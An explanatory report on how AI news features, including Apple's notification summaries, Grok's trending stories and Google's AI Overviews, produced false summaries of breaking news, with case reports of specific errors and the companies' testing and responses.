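# AI summary and answer errors on breaking news

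## How AI systems turn live news into summaries and answers

Breaking news is the first reporting on an event, while the known facts are still changing from hour to hour. Since 2024, technology companies have used AI to write some of what the public reads about such events. Phones summarize news alerts, a social network has published AI-written accounts of what its users are discussing, search engines show AI-written answers above their links, and chatbots answer questions about that morning's events. Much of this text is right, but some has been badly wrong. Phone users have read that a suspect had shot himself, though he was alive, and a joke about a basketball player has appeared as a crime report.

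Each of these products takes in live text, selects some of it, has a model rewrite it and shows the result to users. An error can enter at any step of this content pipeline, and the text that causes it is usually written after the company has tested the product.

### How many people get news from AI

The broadest figures on AI use for news come from the Digital News Report, a yearly online survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. The 2026 edition covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford, which houses the institute. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents used an AI chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. In 2025, it was 15% among people under 25. Only 1% of respondents in 2026 called AI their main source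 of news. Use did not rise in the UK or the US but reached 12% in Greece and 14% in South Korea, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% said they use them to ask follow-up questions, 35% to get the latest news, and 33% to help judge whether a source is reliable. 44% of users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about it, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. This suggests that perhaps half of users do not regularly open the original article, though people's reports of their own clicking are only a rough guide.

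The survey's 10% covers only people who deliberately use a chatbot. Probably far more people come across AI-written text while doing something else. Google reports that more than 2 billion people see its AI-written search answers, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that many of them may not realise a machine wrote the answers.

### Notification summaries

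A notification summary is a short text that a phone's AI writes in place of one or more app alerts. Apple introduced the feature with iOS 18, its 2024 operating system for the iPhone. The AI works from whatever a news app has just sent, usually a headline that an editor wrote. It hardly selects its own material. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for the current iOS 27, the phone summarises notifications that are long or stacked (grouped together), and the user picks which apps to include. The model therefore often has to fit several headlines, perhaps on unrelated subjects, into a line or two.

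The model has to be small enough to run on the phone. Apple (2024) described one with about 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; the largest models have far more. Engineers added an adapter, a small module trained for a single task, and taught it to summarise using examples that a larger model wrote and a filter screened. Apple describes no step in which the phone looks up the story elsewhere, so the model has only the alert to work from.

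Before release, Apple had human graders rate a sample of 750 responses for each use (emails, messages, notifications). They marked each response good, neutral or poor on five dimensions, including groundedness, meaning how closely the summary kept to the original text. Apple acknowledged at the time that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance". For the models it introduced in 2026, Apple also has in-house graders score truthfulness. But no editor checks the summaries before they appear on the lock screen, and newspapers don't see how the phone has reworded their alerts. 9to5Mac, a site that covers Apple, reports that since iOS 26 a notice about possible errors appears when someone first turns on summaries for news apps, and that each news summary carries a label.

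### AI-written stories on trending topics

From 2024, Elon Musk's social network X carried a tab of news stories written by Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. Grok drew on popular posts to write them, as the Columbia Journalism Review described in February 2025. Musk explained the method to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in May 2024. According to TheWrap's *Elon Musk’s Plan For AI News*, he said that Grok sometimes analysed tens of thousands of posts for one summary, that it would not look directly at the text of articles, and that the summary would change as more information came in.

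This design could in principle follow a story more closely than any single article, because witnesses post before reporters publish and the summary keeps updating. Its weakness is that it selects posts by how many people reacted to them, and a good joke or an alarming rumour can easily draw more reactions than a police statement. The model then rewrites the posts as a news story, which removes most of the cues (the author's name, the tone, the replies) that would have helped a reader judge how seriously to take them.

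News Arena India reported that a notice beneath each story said Grok can make mistakes and users should verify its output. Verifying it was not always easy. Kantrowitz first wrote to Musk because Grok had summarised an article in *Time* without linking to it.

### Search overviews

A search overview is an AI-written answer shown above or among a search engine's links. Google's version, AI Overviews, is the best documented. Its pipeline first determines whether to write an overview at all. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), overviews appear when Google's systems have high confidence in the answer's quality and predict that it will add something to the ordinary results. They "may not appear" when up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical, as with breaking stories.

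If the system goes ahead, the next step is retrieval, in which it finds and selects the pages or posts it will base its answer on. Google says in its guide for website owners that its ranking systems fetch relevant, recent pages from its search index, a stored catalogue of the web. The model also generates several related queries at the same time and collects their results. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might also search for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. A customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes an answer from the retrieved pages and links to them.

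Google does not publish the exact rules for when an overview appears, so outsiders have to infer them. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. The sample covered 19 categories, including games and pets, so these rates do not measure how often an overview appears on a story that is still breaking. The Reuters Institute compared UK searches about the Iran war and found that queries directly about the latest news brought up a row of press articles and no overview, while queries about the background brought one up. Google has since announced, in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* (May 2026), that some questions about a developing topic would get a little AI-written context followed by a prominent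 row of articles.

Google says it checks AI Overviews before launch with human quality ratings, side-by-side comparisons and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), and uses automatic filters for spam, explicit material and satire once the feature is running. It does not mention anyone reading individual overviews before they appear. Users cannot turn the feature off, and Google warns them on its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

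### AI assistants with web search

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a chatbot that answers questions, usually with web search. It starts with the user's question and may or may not run a search. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that ChatGPT may search because of what the user asks or because the user has selected search manually. According to another OpenAI help page, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider. Anthropic says that after its model Claude receives search results, it may search several more times before writing an answer with cited sources.

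The model, not the user, often chooses the search terms, and it also chooses among the results. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put the same questions about fresh news to six commercial chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. They found that the chatbots relied on materially different sources for the same events. A person who uses only one chatbot can't notice this. No one reviews the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI advises users to open the cited source and check its date and whether it supports the answer.

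### How a breaking story develops

Reporting on a new event starts out incomplete and changes as facts surface, so what a pipeline can find changes too. For example, suppose a fire breaks out one morning at the ferry terminal in the fictional town of Eastholm.

At 9:50 people nearby post videos of smoke. One of them writes that it sounded like a bomb, and others repeat this as fact. A system that reads posts can draw on many of them, but nearly all are unconfirmed. A search engine has only timetables and old articles about the terminal. The event is a data void, a subject with few or no reliable pages yet. Google uses the term mainly for uncommon or nonsensical searches, where poor pages can surface because there are so few good ones. Breaking news creates the same shortage while thousands of people are searching for the subject.

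At 10:20 a newspaper sends an alert, the first report from a reliable outlet: "Two dead in Eastholm ferry fire." Phones can summarise the alert within seconds. Google's AI features can use the article once Google has indexed it. For a while, search may return this one report and a dozen pages that copy it, so their agreement adds little evidence that the report is correct.

By 11:00 the fire service reports two injured and no deaths, but only some outlets have changed their stories, and posts about a bomb are still spreading. Retrieval can now return pages that contradict each other, so the model has to pick one version or report the disagreement. At noon the newspaper issues a correction saying that nobody died, but the earlier copies stay online. Google asks site owners to update pages when information changes, but it cannot force them to. A correction reaches a phone's notification summary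 only if the newsroom sends a second alert, which the phone may then combine with the first in one line.

Some days later, investigators trace the fire to a faulty cable. By then, almost any search will find long, consistent articles. A system tested at this point has a much easier task than it had when answering users at 10:20.

A model cannot rely on memory at any of the earlier stages. Breaking news is more recent than the training cutoff of every model now in use, the date when its training data ends, so a model must either retrieve the news or guess. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about recent BBC reports fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Much of the remaining accuracy presumably came from general knowledge and from having five options to choose from. A model summarizing notifications cannot retrieve anything, so if an alert is wrong,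 it has no newer information to check it against.

### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

The Eastholm alert also illustrates the difference between faithfulness and factual accuracy, a distinction that much of the evidence depends on. A summary is faithful if it contains only what its source contains, while a statement is factually accurate if it is true, regardless of what is in the source.

A newspaper might run the headline "Two dead in Eastholm ferry fire" when the two people were only hurt. If a phone shortens this to "Ferry fire kills two", the summary is faithful to the headline but false. If the phone garbles it into "Two hurt in Eastholm ferry fire", the summary is unfaithful, because the headline mentions no survivors, and true only by luck. The same kind of error would usually produce a falsehood. Dropping an attribution can also make a true report false. If the police had mistakenly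 said that two people were dead, the headline "Police say two dead in ferry fire" would have been true, but a summary that left out "police say" to save space would have been false.

Xu and colleagues split the overviews they had collected into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages that the overview cited. They found that 11% lacked support. About 4% of all the claims conflicted with the cited page, and about 7% did not appear in the text that the researchers could retrieve from it. This comparison measures faithfulness, so the 89% of claims that matched their sources could still be false if the sources were wrong. The study also found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the overview used them, so steering a system towards better outlets would not by itself stop it from misreporting what those outlets publish.

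The type of test also matters. Apple's grading of 750 sampled responses was a fixed-content test, in which the inputs and correct answers are settled before the system runs. Graders who can see the original alert can judge faithfulness well, but they cannot judge how the system will handle future events. A live test, such as the one by Suzgun and colleagues, uses questions about events that reporters have only just covered. A false-claim audit asks assistants about falsehoods already in circulation. In the Eastholm case, it might ask whether a bomb went off there. A user who believes the rumour might instead ask who planted the bomb. That question contains a false premise, an untrue assumption built into its wording, and an assistant can answer accurately only by rejecting it.

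## Case report: Apple's notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries are an unusually well-documented case. Journalists saved screenshots of the worst errors, and Apple had already described the model and its pre-release tests in some detail.

The feature arrived in autumn 2024 with iOS 18.1 and reached the UK that December. It was part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's suite of AI tools, and ran only on the iPhone 16 range, the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, and some iPads and Macs. When several alerts from one app had piled up, the phone put a single summary on top of the stack, usually with semicolons between the stories. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* explains that tapping the summary revealed the original alerts.

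A small icon marked the text as a summary, but the text appeared beside the news outlet's name and logo. The technology writer John Gruber argued that most users would not know what the icon meant, according to a blog's collection of commentary, *Apple Intelligence News Notification Summaries* (2025). Apple called the feature a beta, or unfinished test version, but advertised it heavily. Users could turn the summaries off, but publishers could not exempt their own alerts.

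### The false alerts

The earliest of the well-known errors dates from 21 November 2024. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative outlet ProPublica, posted a screenshot of three New York Times alerts that a phone had condensed into one line: "Netanyahu arrested; Jussie Smollett's conviction overturned; Matt Gaetz withdraws from consideration." The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, but nobody had arrested him. The BBC, which reported the error in December, did not have the original alert and could not independently verify the screenshot, and the New York Times declined to comment. If the screenshot is genuine, the model seems to have left out the word "warrant".

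The feature became notorious for an error in December, in the week of its UK launch. A summary of three BBC News alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. The other two items, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC did not release the original Mangione alert at first, so outsiders could only guess at the cause of the error. *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*, published by the BBC the following month, included the alert. It began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" and went on to mention his fight against extradition to New York.

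The mistake is fairly easy to trace by comparing the summary with the alert. "CEO shooting suspect" is headline shorthand for a man suspected of shooting a chief executive. The summary dropped "CEO" and "suspect" and created a new event by turning "shooting" into something Mangione was doing and adding a victim, "himself", who appears nowhere in the alert. It also left out the outburst, which was the actual news.

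Two more errors followed on Friday 3 January 2025. A summary in the BBC News app began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship", hours before the darts player was due to play in the final. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* traced the error to a story about his semi-final win the night before, and included a screenshot of the original alerts. The summary had left out the round of the tournament. On the same day, a summary in the BBC Sport app correctly had Littler facing Michael van Gerwen in the final, so someone with both apps could have seen contradictory summaries under the BBC's name.

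That second summary also wrongly attached a claim about one man's private life to another. It read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay", but Nadal is Spanish, and according to the BBC the line appeared to relate to a story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* describes the error as a confusion between that story and one about Nadal. These accounts imply different faults. If the stack contained alerts about both men, the model merged them. If there was only one alert and it left out the Brazilian's name, as headlines often do to attract clicks, the model may have supplied the most famous tennis player in its training data. The BBC's screenshot of original alerts doesn't show which fault occurred, because it came from the News app rather than the Sport app.

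The fifth error concerned the Golden Globes, a film and television awards ceremony held that same month. AppleInsider gives the headline as "Nikki Glaser killed as host of the Golden Globes". Glaser is a comedian, and "killed" here is slang for delighting the audience, which the words "as host" make clear to a reader who knows the idiom. The phone's summary used the literal meaning and stated that she had been killed at the ceremony.

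Other reports are less detailed. The BBC mentions a faulty summary of a New York Times story about the fourth anniversary of the Capitol riot but does not quote it. Journalists and others on social media also reported bad summaries of Sky News and Washington Post alerts. Geoffrey Fowler, the Post's technology columnist, wrote in mid-January that one summary of the paper's alerts had got "every fact wrong".

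As far as anyone has shown, the original alerts in all five main cases were true. The summaries were unfaithful to the alerts, and a person comparing the two could have spotted most of the errors without knowing about later events. Breaking news matters here because an alert about an unfinished event often depends on a word or two that marks how far things have gone, such as "suspect", "warrant" or "semi-final". These words look expendable when space is short, but removing them can make a summary report an outcome that has not happened.

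Stacking notifications creates another problem. Adam Engst, another technology writer, complained that the summaries combined unrelated articles, or information that had changed several times since the first alert. In the second case, the older alerts may have been accurate when they arrived, so the model has to determine which alert is still correct.

### From the complaint to the suspension

The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024, and Apple declined to comment publicly. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to withdraw the feature. Apple did not respond formally to the BBC's concerns until 6 January 2025. It said that the summaries were optional and still in beta, that users could report any they found unexpected, and that an update in the coming weeks would make it clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text.

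This did not satisfy the critics. Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders said that a clearer label "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to check whether the news was true. The National Union of Journalists, a British trade union, also wanted the feature removed.

Some technology writers thought the problem began with the headlines themselves. Jason Snell, who has written thousands of headlines, pointed out that a headline is already a summary of an article, and that many headline writers now leave out information on purpose to make people click. Snell wanted Apple to let news apps opt out, and to handle a stack of unrelated headlines differently from a thread of messages on one subject. Gruber disagreed about the opt-out, asking whether a notification belongs to the developer who sends it or the user who receives it, and thought clearer marking might be enough.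 The dispute is partly about whose reputation is at stake. A user can decline the feature, but the BBC could not stop a phone from showing false news under its name to people who had accepted it.

Apple suspended its news summaries on 16 January, about a day after Fowler's complaint. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported that the test version of iOS 18.3 made summaries "temporarily unavailable" for all apps in the News & Entertainment category. The New York Times' *Apple Plans to Disable A.I. Features Summarizing News Notifications* (2025) adds that Apple told developers it was improving the feature and planned to bring it back.

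Other kinds of app kept their summaries, which now appeared in italics on the lock screen. Users could also turn summaries off for a particular app from the lock screen, and the settings warned that summaries "may contain errors". Apple had suspended summaries for a whole category of apps rather than try to filter out particular kinds of alert. This removed the immediate risk to news outlets without requiring Apple to say what had gone wrong inside the model.

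### The return in iOS 26

Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025, in the fourth beta of iOS 26. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, Apple said it had improved them and addressed issues that could cause confusion with headlines. After installing the update, users chose whether to turn on summaries for news and entertainment apps, communication and social apps, and all other apps.

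9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes the bright red warning shown to anyone who chose the news category: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Each news summary also appeared in italics, with the words "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". This answered part of the BBC's complaint, since readers could now see that Apple Intelligence had written the summary. The changes did less for accuracy, because the warning appeared during setup, perhaps months before a bad summary arrived, and verifying a summary meant opening the stack and reading the alerts it was supposed to replace.

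### The model behind the summaries

In the technical report on its first Apple Intelligence models, Apple (2024) explains how it fitted a language model onto a phone. Engineers cut a model with 6.4 billion parameters down to about 3 billion and trained the smaller version partly to imitate a larger one. They then compressed it, storing each parameter in an average of 3.7 bits instead of the usual 16. Compression often reduces quality somewhat, and Apple recovered the lost quality by adding adapters.

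Apple trained a further adapter for summaries because the basic model, though good at summarising in general, did not follow the designers' specifications for each kind of summary strictly enough. The training material consisted of emails, messages and notifications from public datasets, outside vendors and Apple's own staff. The larger model wrote summaries of these, which Apple then filtered. Simple rules removed summaries with the wrong length, format or voice, and other models then screened for harder problems, including lack of entailment, where a summary does not follow from the source text. Apple discarded most of the examples in this way.

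An entailment filter is meant to catch errors like "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", which does not follow from the BBC's alert. But Apple describes using the filter on training examples, not on the summaries that phones generate. When the finished system runs, other models check its inputs and outputs for potential harm. A false summary can be inoffensive, so the claim that Littler had won a darts tournament would presumably have passed these checks.

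The report also describes a weakness that Apple tried to fix. When a message contained a question or an instruction, the small model tended to answer the question or follow the instruction instead of summarising the message. Engineers collected such messages, used the larger model to summarise them correctly and added the results to the training data. They could do this because they had noticed the pattern before release. The report describes no comparable work on headline shorthand.

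### What Apple tested before release

Apple graded 750 responses for each use, as already described, and the technical report explains how the marking worked. The graders were full-time Apple employees with degrees in writing-related subjects. They saw the specification, the original text and the summary, and marked these five qualities:

- composition, meaning grammar, spelling, brevity and general readability
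- comprehensiveness, meaning whether the summary captured the essential points
- groundedness, which a summary could fail by exaggerating, inferring or inventing details
- following instructions, meaning whether it met the requirements on style and format
- harmfulness, meaning whether it contained unsafe content

A summary counted as good only if all five marks were good, and as poor if any mark was poor. Of the 750 notification summaries, 74.9% were good, 10.0% were poor and the remaining 15.1% were in between. The share of poor summaries was lower for emails (7.2%) and higher for messages (15.9%).

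Apple also tested three open models, two of them more than twice the size of its own. On notifications, the best of the three produced 60.9% good summaries, and at least 12.9% of each model's summaries were poor. The comparison suggests that training for the task mattered more than size, but it favoured Apple because Apple had trained its adapter to follow the specification that the graders applied.

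The 10% figure covers summaries marked poor for any reason, including clumsy grammar or the wrong format, so it doesn't show how many were false. Apple does not break the results down by quality, and the share marked poor for groundedness could have been anywhere from zero to 10%. Still, Apple knew before release that one in ten notification summaries fell short of its own standards in some way.

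Apple also tested the summaries on adversarial examples, inputs chosen to provoke a particular failure, and reports that in over 99% of them the summary "did not amplify sensitive content". The test measured only whether sensitive material in the original became worse in the summary, and Apple does not describe the examples or say how many there were. The Mangione summary might have counted as a failure, since it turned an outburst into a shooting, but the Littler summary involved nothing sensitive. Apple came closer to describing what happened when it admitted, in the same overview and months before the first complaint, that summaries occasionally lose important nuance.

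Apple has only partly described the 750 notifications. It says that it drew on open-source, licensed and proprietary datasets and aimed to imitate what users would receive. The sample mixed single items with stacks, and varied in length and type of content. It very likely included news alerts, but Apple does not say how many, whether any stack combined unrelated stories, or whether any alert concerned an event still in progress. A sample of 750 would also probably miss an error that occurs once in several thousand summaries.

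Apple could still have foreseen these errors. Its graders had a category for invented details, and "shoots himself" would surely have failed it. Apple could have tested the summaries on old headlines, many of which share features with the alerts that later caused trouble, such as compressed noun phrases, idioms and withheld names.

### Evidence since the return

AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's on-device model for social bias rather than news accuracy, but one of the research organisation's experiments is relevant to invented details. When the model summarised 900 ambiguous social scenarios, it invented an association 15% of the time, and in 72% of those cases the association followed a stereotype. Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third of the size, invented an association in 6% of cases. In another experiment, with 70,000 ambiguous scenarios about people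 at work, the summaries tied a pronoun to a particular profession 77% of the time, although the text did not make clear whom the pronoun referred to.

A model that resolves ambiguities in its source might well misread "shooting suspect", or name a tennis player the headline didn't name. The comparison with Gemma also makes it harder to blame the errors only on the small size of a phone's model. But the scenarios were designed to be ambiguous, unlike most news alerts, so the 15% is a poor guide to how often news summaries are wrong. Apple had also introduced new models in 2025, so AI Forensics probably tested a successor to the model behind the 2024 errors.

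In June 2026 Apple announced another generation of its models, including a new 3-billion-parameter model for phones and, for the most capable devices, a 20-billion-parameter model that uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. In side-by-side tests on general text, graders preferred the new small model on 45.6% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 23.3%. This is progress, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes errors, because graders can prefer one summary to another when both are accurate or both are misleading. Apple gave feature-specific results for synthetic voices and dictation, but no accuracy figure for notification summaries, in news or any other category. It promised updated evaluations in a technical report later that summer.

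### How common the errors were

The screenshots show that the errors happened and, where the original alert survives, how they happened, but they can't show how often. The four BBC and New York Times summaries quoted above contained eleven items, four of which were false. That proportion is not a usable estimate of the error rate across Apple's news summaries, because people posted these ones for their errors.

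The publicised cases might equally be a small part of the total. The BBC points out that most people's summaries are probably unique, since they depend on the device and on which alerts arrive together. An error may therefore appear on only a few phones and disappear when their owners clear their notifications. Schwencke and Fowler were journalists who followed the news and could recognise a mistake. Apple asked users to report unexpected summaries, but as the commentator Chris Pepper observed, a reader who believes a false summary has no reason to report it. By early January 2025, Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received.

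Users' general impressions do not show how often the summaries are wrong. Gruber called the mistakes embarrassing but found the summaries useful overall, while another technology writer, Nick Heer, called them "routinely wrong". Both could be describing their own phones accurately. The error rate since the feature's return is also unclear. If fewer errors have made headlines, the model may have improved, fewer people may have turned on news summaries, or journalists may have lost interest. Separating these explanations would require a large sample of summaries, collected without regard to whether they were wrong, together with the original alerts. Apple could gather such a sample from volunteers or from its own test phones.

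## Case reports: jokes, rumours and satire presented as news

Apple's model apparently made true alerts false by shortening them. Other systems have made errors because they drew on jokes, rumours, satire and at least one story that people planted to fool AI. Readers could usually tell what this material was where it first appeared, but the AI-written versions left out the cues.

Grok's trending stories on X are the clearest cases involving breaking news, because Grok wrote them from posts about that day's events. Most of the famous errors in search overviews came from pages that were years old. Those errors show a failure to recognise humour, but they reveal little about how a system handles an event that is still unfolding.

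### Grok's first trending stories

X began testing AI-written news stories in early April 2024. Quartz reported that they replaced the site's trending section for paying users, and that each consisted of a headline and a paragraph that Grok wrote from the latest posts. By mid-April, the press had covered at least four false ones.

The most alarming headline was "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", which appeared on Thursday 4 April. Iran had not attacked Israel, but X promoted the headline in Explore, its page for trending topics, on the first day of an updated version of the page. According to Mashable's report, reproduced in *Elon Musk and AI chatbot Grok* (2024), the story was easy to believe. Retaliation seemed plausible because an Israeli airstrike on Iran's embassy in Syria had killed two generals and other officers earlier that week.

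Accounts of the posts behind the headline differ. According to France 24's *Musk's X publishes fake news headline on Iran-Israel* (2024), verified users (anyone could buy X's verification badge by then) had started spamming a false story about an Iranian attack. If so, Grok repeated a rumour that some people were presenting as fact. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) instead traces the headline to users' speculation about a possible attack, which would mean that Grok reported a possible event as one that had happened, much as Apple's model turned a darts player's semi-final win into a championship.

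On either account, Grok had no report from a witness or a news agency, only a large number of posts. An editor who saw thousands of people writing about missiles would want to know whether any of them was in Tel Aviv, and would be suspicious if no news agency had the story. Grok had no such check, at least as Musk described the method a month later. It did not look at the text of articles, so the lack of news agency reports could not count against the posts. Outsiders can't see how Grok weighed one post against another, but a topic needed many posts to trend, and many people repeating a claim can look like confirmation. Promoting the headline in Explore probably added to the problem, since people who saw it there would have posted about it too.

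Nine days later, Iran did fire missiles and drones at Israel. A filter for implausible headlines would therefore have helped little on 4 April, and one strict enough to block the false story might also have blocked the true one. It would have taken fresh evidence from outside X to tell the two stories apart.

After an earthquake shook New York on 5 April, people on X mocked the city's mayor, Eric Adams, for his readiness to send police into the subway. Windows Report's *Elon Musk's Grok AI does more harm than good* quotes one of the posts: "Eric Adams gonna send more cops into the subway to catch the earthquake." In another version, according to The Decoder, the police would shoot the earthquake before it could happen again. Grok presented the jokes about the city's response as news, under the headline "Adams vs. Earthquake: 50,000 Cops in Subway Shutdown".

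On 8 April a solar eclipse crossed North America, and X users joked that they didn't know where the sun had gone. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse* reported that Grok's story had the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled". The headline was false, because astronomers predict eclipses many years ahead.

Grok would hardly have needed to retrieve fresh facts here. Its training data must have included a great deal about eclipses, and it would very likely have answered correctly if a user had asked what causes them. Yet the trending story followed the posts, most likely because the model's task was to summarise what people were saying and it did not use what it had learned in training to question the material. Testing it before release on posts from an earlier eclipse could have exposed this, since people make the same jokes every time.

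### The "brick-vandalism spree"

Basketball fans call a badly missed shot a brick. On 16 April 2024, Klay Thompson of the Golden State Warriors missed all ten of his shots in a loss to the Sacramento Kings that eliminated his team from the play-in tournament. Fans joked that he had been throwing bricks. Soon afterwards, X's trending list included a story by Grok about Thompson's "Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree".

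Axelrod (2024), a sports journalist, reproduced the text of Grok's story and traced it to a viral post from an account run by fans of the Los Angeles Lakers, a rival team. The story accused Thompson of vandalising several houses in Sacramento. It said that residents had reported shattered windows, the authorities were investigating and Thompson had not yet issued a statement. It also said that the community was shaken, no injuries had been reported and the motive was unclear. The story briefly rose to number five on the trending list.

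Thompson, Sacramento and the bricks all came from the game and the jokes about it. According to The Decoder, the chatbot made up most of the rest, including the broken windows, the investigation and the absence of injuries. Nobody has published every post that Grok drew on, so a fan may have joked about broken windows too. But fans are unlikely to have posted that the motive remained unclear, which is a standard line in local crime reports. Once the model had treated the bricks as real, it probably filled in what a story about vandalism usually contains.

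Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, applies the term to outputs that seem plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. Hallucinations can arise without anyone intending to deceive, and they persist in systems that search the web. In the Thompson story, they also hid the original error. A reader who saw only "Klay Thompson threw bricks in Sacramento" might have guessed the joke, but the invented police investigation made the literal meaning seem certain.

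Some of the added details were true because there had been no vandalism. Nobody had reported injuries, and Thompson had not commented. Someone checking the story one claim at a time could have confirmed both statements without noticing that the event had never happened.

According to Axelrod, Grok also presented a joke about Thompson's teammate Chris Paul as news after the same game, celebrating him for being "three years sober" from an addiction to the NBA Finals, basketball's championship series. Axelrod also mentions false headlines about motor racing, professional wrestling and the death of O. J. Simpson, the former American football player, but does not quote them.

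The misreading of "throwing bricks" resembles Apple's error with the comedian who "killed" as host of the Golden Globes. Both idioms are older than the products that misread them, and an evaluator could have put them in a fixed-content test. Such a test would not easily reproduce a crowd of thousands making the same joke within an hour, in a system that used the crowd's size to choose its subject.

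Grok has recognised humour under easier conditions. In May 2025, a journalist at Gizmodo (2025) asked it whether a post by the comedy account Dril, about a household budget with $3,600 for candles, was true. Grok correctly answered that the post was satire, and even guessed that the question was a test. People had been quoting and explaining that joke for years, so Grok could have learned about it in training. It also had only one post to judge, and the user had asked directly whether it was true. None of these conditions applied to the jokes about Thompson, and a year of development separated the two models, so one success with an old joke is weak evidence about new ones. Around the same time, X users were asking Grok to verify war footage. The results were poor, and DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined them systematically.

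X's standing response to these errors was the notice under each story. The Decoder doubted that such a notice would be enough to legally justify falsehoods about celebrities. The notice was also a weak safeguard in practice. Readers could check the eclipse story by looking outside, but to check a headline about a missile strike on a distant city, they had to search for reports that did not exist and conclude from their absence that nothing had happened.

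### Old satire in search overviews

Google made AI Overviews widely available in the US in May 2024, and within two weeks people were sharing its mistakes. In the most famous one, a search for how many rocks a person should eat each day returned the answer that geologists recommend "at least one small rock a day". The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* found almost the same words in a 2021 headline from The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. For a search about what colour of highlighter the CIA uses, the overview's answer was "black", a joke The Onion had published in 2005 about the agency's habit of blacking out text in documents.

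The first source was three years old and the second nineteen, and neither was about an event in progress. The Onion is among the best-known satirical publications in the world. Both overviews followed their sources closely and might have scored well on a narrow measure of faithfulness, but neither mentioned that the publication is satirical.

Two other errors from the same weeks involved context lost in different ways. One overview suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. Morris (2024), in *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, traced this to what seems to have been a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. Another overview listed US presidents who had graduated from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and said that Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, graduated in 2005. Its source was a page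 from the university listing alumni who shared presidents' names. The page explained this, but the overview left the explanation out.

In its fullest reply, which Morris quotes, Google said the examples were "generally very uncommon queries" and "aren't representative of most people's experiences". The spokesperson said that the vast majority of overviews provided high-quality information, and that Google had "conducted extensive testing" before the launch and would use "these isolated examples" to refine its systems. The A.V. Club reported that Google also told the broadcaster CNBC that some of the examples were fakes and that it could not reproduce others.

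Google was surely right that few people had ever asked how many rocks to eat, but that rarity helps explain the error as well as excuse it. Nutritionists don't write about eating rocks, so a joke may be the closest match a search engine can find. This shortage of serious sources is a data void, which also occurs in the first minutes of a breaking story. Searches about a new event are also rare until it happens, when many people search for it at once. If Google tested mainly on common searches, it would have missed both kinds of query.

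Extensive testing is a weaker defence in the case of The Onion, because its jokes had been public for years and Google could have tested them without having to predict anything. An evaluator could have turned a few hundred satirical headlines into questions and checked the answers. The writer Parker Molloy ran further tests of this sort after the launch and found that the system could not tell satire from news, according to The A.V. Club. Google later restricted the use of satire in overviews. Its May 2024 statements did not specify whether the testing had covered satire.

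Ben Black runs *Cwmbran Life*, a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, and used to publish a prank every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that Cwmbran held a Guinness World Record for the most roundabouts per square kilometre. The next day he updated the article to explain that it was a joke. By 2025 a Google AI overview was presenting the record as fact (TechSpot, 2025). Black told the BBC it was "really scary" that someone searching for roads in Wales might believe it.

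The hoax was five years old, and Black had corrected it within a day. But a larger publication had run the story as news and refused to take it down when he asked, so his correction may not have reached every copy. The overview may have relied on that copy, which had no label marking the story as a joke, or on Black's own page, in which case the system ignored his label. TechSpot assumes that it used the original, and argues that language models probably recognise famous satirists such as The Onion but could not have known that a story on a real local news site was a joke. The rock advice shows that a satirist's fame did not prevent this kind of error a year earlier, though Google may have improved its handling of well-known satirists in between.

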